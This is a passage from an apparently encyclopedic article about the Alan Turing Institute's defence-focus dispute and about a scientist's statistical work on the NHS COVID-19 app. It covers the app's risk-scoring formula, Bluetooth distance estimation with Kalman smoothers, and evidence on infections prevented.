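Defence then became the subject of a dispute about the whole institute. In July 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, told the Turing to concentrate on defence (BBC, *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence*). The following month staff complained to the Charity Commission that the institute was at risk of collapse, and said Kyle had threatened to withdraw its funding if it did not prioritise defence. The chair, Doug Gurr, replied that the Turing would "step up at a time of national need", but that defence should not be its "sole focus" and some health and environmental work would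 continue (BBC, *UK's Turing AI Institute responds to staff anger about defence focus*). Campaigners at Drone Wars UK still expected socially useful research to suffer (*Killing By Code*).

In October 2025 the institute announced a programme that kept health and the environment alongside defence and national security. National Technology News' *Alan Turing Institute announces new programme to defend UK against cyber-attacks* describes its plans to protect energy, transport and utilities.

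In spring 2026 UKRI, the government's research funding body, published *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, which recommended narrowing the institute to a single mission with "national resilience, security and defence at its core". The review panel found clear evidence of scientific excellence but judged that strategic alignment and value for money were "not yet satisfactory". That April the Turing also opened a defence research centre, AI for Data-Driven Advantage, to study and advise on how the armed forces can use AI responsibly and effectively. Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reported that by 30 November a further review had found "positive progress" on value for money.

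## Estimating infection risk in the NHS COVID-19 app

Briers began working on the NHS COVID-19 app in 2020, while he was still directing the Turing's defence programme. The app used Bluetooth signals between phones to work out who had spent long enough near an infected person to be at risk. Briers gave his title as Lead Scientist in *NHS COVID-19 app*, a set of slides from March 2021.

Briers was one of many people behind the app. Epidemiologists at Oxford led by Christophe Fraser proposed it in March 2020 and later drew up a blueprint for the risk score, according to the Big Data Institute's *Digital contact tracing for SARS-CoV-2*. NHSX, the health service's digital unit, ran the first version, and the NHS Test and Trace programme ran the second. Zühlke, a Swiss software company, was the main commercial developer and had 70 staff on the second version. Briers and his colleagues at the Turing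 worked on the statistics, turning signals into distances and distances into a risk score.

### Two versions of the app

NHSX tried out the first version on the Isle of Wight in May 2020. A user who felt ill could report symptoms without a test and upload a record of recent encounters to a central database, which scored each encounter and sent out the alerts. More than 150 academics at British universities signed a statement of concern about this design, according to *Tech-driven approaches to public health* (Dawda, Allsopp and colleagues, 2021). Such records could reveal who had met whom.

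The government dropped the first version in June for a more basic reason. It worked patchily on Android phones and barely at all on iPhones, according to *Making contact* (Trendall, 2021). Zühlke had tested this version independently, and the head of its British business told Trendall that the company had recommended stopping.

The second version, launched in England and Wales on 24 September 2020, used exposure notification, the system Google and Apple had built into their phones. Each phone broadcasts a random code that changes every 10 to 20 minutes, and stores the codes it receives from others. When a user tests positive and agrees to share the result, other phones download that user's codes, look for matches and calculate the risk themselves. No central database holds a list of contacts. Some of the people Dawda and colleagues interviewed thought this had deprived the health service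 of data it could have used to manage the epidemic.

### Scoring an encounter

Briers, Charalambides and Holmes (2020), in *Risk scoring calculation for the current NHSx contact tracing app*, set out the formula for the first version. The risk score of an encounter is a product of five terms:

r = α × c × D × I × δt

Here α stands for characteristics of the infected person, such as age or severity of symptoms, and c for the setting, such as indoors or outdoors. The app knew neither, and both were still set to 1 in March 2021. The last term, δt, is the length of the encounter in minutes. D depends on the distance d in metres:

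D = min(1, 1/d²)

Anything closer than a metre counts fully, two metres counts a quarter and four metres a sixteenth. I is infectiousness, which depends on s, the number of days from noon on the day symptoms began to the encounter:

I = exp(−½ × ((s + 0.3) / 2.75)²)

This is a bell curve that peaks about seven hours before that noon. The app added up the scores from all of a person's encounters with people who had reported symptoms and sent an alert if the total reached 1.83.

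The alert threshold comes from a public health guideline. It is the score for 15 minutes at two metres, three days after the infected person's symptoms began. The distance term D is 0.25 and the infectiousness term I is 0.487, so the score is 0.25 × 0.487 × 15, or 1.83. The same encounter on the day symptoms began would score 3.73, about twice the threshold, and at one metre on that day two minutes would be enough for an alert. The score is very sensitive to errors in distance, and would quadruple if the app mistook two metres for one.

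Briers and colleagues acknowledged that it was unclear what a given score meant. They suggested reading it as a probability:

probability of infection = 1 − ν^r

where ν is the chance of escaping infection after an encounter that scores 1. If ν were 0.99, a score of 1.83 would mean a 1.8% chance of infection, and a score ten times as high would mean about 17%. This also gives a reason for adding scores together, because the chances of escaping several independent encounters multiply. With data on who had become infected, statisticians could estimate ν, and the app could release people from isolation early if they stayed well.

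Thomas House, a statistician at Manchester, criticised the infectiousness curve in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to DHSC press release on Test & Trace app* (August 2020). He traced the curve's source through earlier papers to Chinese data from early February, and objected that Britain was developing its app with six-month-old estimates from another country. He wanted several independent groups to supply the science.

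### Inferring distance from Bluetooth

The formula needs a distance, but a phone measures only RSSI, the strength of the Bluetooth signal it receives. Bodies, pockets, walls and the angle of the phone all change this strength. In open space, doubling the distance weakens the signal by about 6 decibels. In *Inferring proximity from Bluetooth Low Energy RSSI with Unscented Kalman Smoothers*, Lovett, Briers and colleagues (2020) fitted a simple model to readings from one type of iPhone. They found that readings at any fixed distance had a standard deviation of nearly 10 decibels, so a single reading is hardly enough to distinguish one metre from two.

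Their answer was to use the whole sequence of readings, in a state-space model like those used for tracking. The hidden state is the distance D_t between the phones at time t, and the measurement is the signal:

D_t+1 = |D_t + w|

X_t = μ(D_t) + v

In the first line, the distance changes by a small random amount w at each step, and the vertical bars keep it from going below zero. In the second, X_t is the logarithm of the absolute value of the signal reading, μ(D_t) is the value expected at that distance, and v is noise. The model is cruder than one for aircraft because it has no speed or heading. It assumes only that people seldom go from one metre apart to five in a second.

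An ordinary Kalman smoother needs the expected measurement to change linearly with the state, but Bluetooth signal strength doesn't change linearly with distance. The unscented Kalman smoother instead takes a few chosen distances around its current estimate, calculates the expected signal at each, and fits a bell curve to the results. It treats most of the dip from a single weak reading among several strong ones as noise, caused for example by a hand over the phone. It can also estimate the distance in gaps between readings. The computation grows only in proportion to the length of the encounter, so the method needs far less computation than the particle smoothers of Briers's doctorate.

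Lovett and colleagues tested five versions on recordings from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In 26 of the recordings, people were told to stay within six feet of each other for 15 minutes, and in 19 they were told to stay at least ten feet apart. The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen high-risk encounter a higher score than a randomly chosen low-risk one. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect method has an AUC of 1.

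The best smoother scored 0.823. A standard machine-learning method that treated each reading separately scored 0.5, no better than chance. The gap probably overstates the smoother's advantage, since the other four versions scored between 0.538 and 0.756 and there were only 45 recordings. On a second set of recordings, from Trinity College Dublin, the same smoother did worse than the other versions. Lovett and colleagues concluded that using the sequence of readings helped, but found no strong reason to prefer one version.

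### What ran on people's phones

The smoother was released to the public on 29 October 2020, after Google and Apple began giving apps more detailed signal data. Steve Freeman, a Zühlke consultant who described the work, wrote that the Turing team handed over a prototype in Python. The engineers had expected only to translate it, but the translation was too slow for a phone. They rewrote it twice and made it faster by noticing that most of the calculation involved a single dimension. Because the app counted as a medical device, the scientists also had to validate their results, which they did with a separate program that used particle filtering.

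The update also changed the threshold. The September launch had added infectiousness to the live score, which lowered scores, so the threshold should have come down from 900 to 180. It did not, according to a government blog post, *How the NHS COVID-19 app is making the most...* (2020), so for its first five weeks the app missed encounters it should have caught. The October update set the threshold at 120. The post gives no units, but if these are seconds at full infectiousness, 120 is two minutes within a metre, close to the 1.83 minutes of the May formula. The update also ended the "possible exposure" messages that phones had been showing to people not at high risk.

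Like the May formula, the live calculation multiplied distance, duration and infectiousness together. According to the NHS's *Risk-scoring algorithm* (2020), a phone sampled signals for about four seconds every 3.6 minutes on average. Later accounts divide encounters into windows of up to 30 minutes, which would give the smoother about eight samples in each. Infectiousness came to have only three levels. Fraser, Kendall and colleagues, in *Epidemiology of the NHS COVID-19 contact tracing app*, give its weight as 2.5 from two days before symptoms to three days after, 1 for the next six days, and zero otherwise.

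Suppose two friends sit two metres apart in a pub for 20 minutes, and one develops symptoms the next day and tests positive. The other's phone estimates the distance from the signals. If 15 minutes at two metres with an infectiousness of 1 counts as one unit, this encounter, with an infectiousness of 2.5, scores 20/15 × 2.5, or 3.3. The threshold in 2021 was 1.11 on this scale, so the second friend gets an alert. If the symptoms had begun five days before they met, the score would have been 1.33, still enough for an alert, but a 15-minute encounter would have scored 1 and produced no alert.

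The sources differ on how the app assessed longer meetings. According to the NHS document, it added up all of a day's encounters with the same person, but according to Fraser and colleagues, it judged each window separately. Either the app changed or the public description was wrong. If the app judged each window separately, a whole afternoon four metres from someone with an infectiousness of 1 would never have triggered an alert, because no window could have scored more than 0.5.

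Briers's slides show that by March 2021 the team had developed a full probabilistic model of infection, but the app was not using it. Instead, the app fed a sophisticated estimate of distance into a simple formula. Briers calls the resulting score "heuristic", meaning that it came from a reasonable rule rather than a full model of infection.

The same slides report field tests at an outdoor barbecue, a pub, a bus, an office and a conference, with up to 20 people carrying different phones in different ways. The AUC for telling high-risk encounters from medium-risk ones was about 0.84, much better than for earlier versions of the app. At that level, the app would still rank the medium-risk encounter higher in roughly one of every six pairs. It generally did better outdoors than indoors, where the virus spreads more easily. Briers gave no margin of error or number of encounters. The AUC also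 does not give the share of alerts that were correct, which depends on the threshold and on how common risky encounters are.

### Did the score predict infection?

Field tests could check distances but not whether people became infected. *Digital measurement of SARS-CoV-2 transmission risk from 7 million contacts* (Ferretti, Wymant and colleagues, 2023) compared the app's risk score with whether people who received alerts between April 2021 and February 2022 later reported a positive test. About 240,000 of them did. Briers and Charalambides were among the paper's 14 authors.

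The chance of infection in a single window rose almost exactly in proportion to the score, by about 0.3 percentage points for each unit. This is good evidence for the simple formula, at least above the alert threshold, since the phones sent no data on windows below it. The figures understate the true risk because many infected people never took or reported a test.

Ferretti and colleagues' results were less favourable to the 15-minute rule. Half of the contacts lasted less than about 40 minutes, but 82% of the infections they attributed to recorded contacts came from exposures of more than an hour. A one-hour threshold would have alerted fewer than half as many people while keeping over 80% of the benefit. Total time together also predicted infection better than the riskiest single window, which the app used. Total time and the local level of infection together predicted a positive test with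 an AUC of 0.73. The AUC of 0.84 from the field tests is not comparable because it measured how well the app recognised risky encounters, most of which do not lead to infection.

### Estimates of infections prevented

The Isle of Wight trial could not show whether an app worked, because the island got the rest of the test-and-trace programme at the same time. *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App* (Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues, 2021) gave the first national estimates. Briers, a co-author, helped to conceive, fund and supervise the study, while Wymant, Ferretti and Fraser did the formal analysis. By the end of 2020 the app had about 16.5 million regular users and had sent 1.7 million alerts. About 6% of the people alerted later reported a positive test.

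One of their two methods was a model that multiplied five quantities: the number of alerts, the share of recipients who were infected, the share of their onward infections that an alert came early enough to prevent, how well people quarantined, and the number of later cases each infection would have led to. The last quantity matters a great deal, because only about 100,000 infected people received alerts, so an estimate of 284,000 cases prevented amounts to nearly three for each of them.

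In the other method, Wymant and colleagues matched each local authority with neighbours that had similar case rates before the launch, then tested whether areas with more app users had fewer cases afterwards. They adjusted for income, poverty and how rural each area was. Each extra percentage point of users was associated with 2.3% fewer cases (95% confidence interval 1.5% to 3.0%), compared with 0.8% in the model.

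In *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales*, which Briers did not co-author, Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues (2023) extended the model to the app's first year. They estimated that the app had prevented 44,000 hospitalisations, with a range of 20,000 to 60,000.

| Study and method | Period | Cases prevented | Deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wymant and colleagues, model | Launch to December 2020 | 284,000 (108,000–450,000) | 4,200 (1,600–6,600) |
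| Wymant and colleagues, matched neighbours | Launch to December 2020 | 594,000 (317,000–914,000) | 8,700 (4,700–13,500) |
| Kendall and colleagues, model | September 2020 to September 2021 | 1 million (450,000–1.4 million) | 9,600 (4,600–13,000) |

Only the matched-neighbour ranges are confidence intervals. The other ranges show how the estimates change with the assumptions, especially about how much people cut their contacts after an alert. Kendall and colleagues assumed a 60% cut until May 2021 and 40% after that, based on little data. They could not repeat the matched-neighbour comparison because people were travelling more and immunity differed from place to place. In his March 2021 slides, Briers presented only the higher of the two estimates for 2020, rounded to 600,000.

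### The missing trial

Nobody ran a randomised trial. Allyson Pollock, a professor of public health at Newcastle, called this "unacceptable" in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that the NHS COVID-19 app has been updated*, and pointed out that regulators would not approve a medicine or vaccine on such evidence. She also argued that if 6% of the people alerted were infected, 94 in every 100 were isolating unnecessarily. The true number was probably somewhat lower, since many infections went unreported. Contact tracing by telephone also found a similar infection rate among close contacts, 6.9%. But her point about the burden of isolation stands, because none of these studies weighed the infections prevented against the days people lost to isolation.

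The lack of a trial matters most for the comparison of neighbouring areas. Areas with more app users were richer and more rural, and people who install a health app may also be more careful about masks and distance. Wymant and colleagues acknowledged this as their main limitation. They argued that matching removed the link between later app use and case rates before the launch, a link that should have remained if careful residents explained the result. They accepted that some bias could be left, in which case the model's lower estimate would be nearer the truth. But the model leaves out any effect of users keeping their distance to avoid an alert, and they thought the real effect probably lay between the two estimates.

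Kendall and colleagues also described the October update as an accidental experiment. Alerts per case rose 2.9-fold, and the estimated effect rose by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8. The 2.8 comes from the model, which would produce a similar rise whenever alerts increased, so it is not independent evidence. The 2.4 comes from matched neighbours and is more persuasive, but a national lockdown and a new variant arrived in the same weeks. The secondary analyses by Wymant and colleagues also gave conflicting results about the change. In one, more app use before the update was associated with slightly more cases, and in another the app's effect was larger before the update than after. Over the whole period, though, every version of the comparison showed fewer cases where more people used the app.
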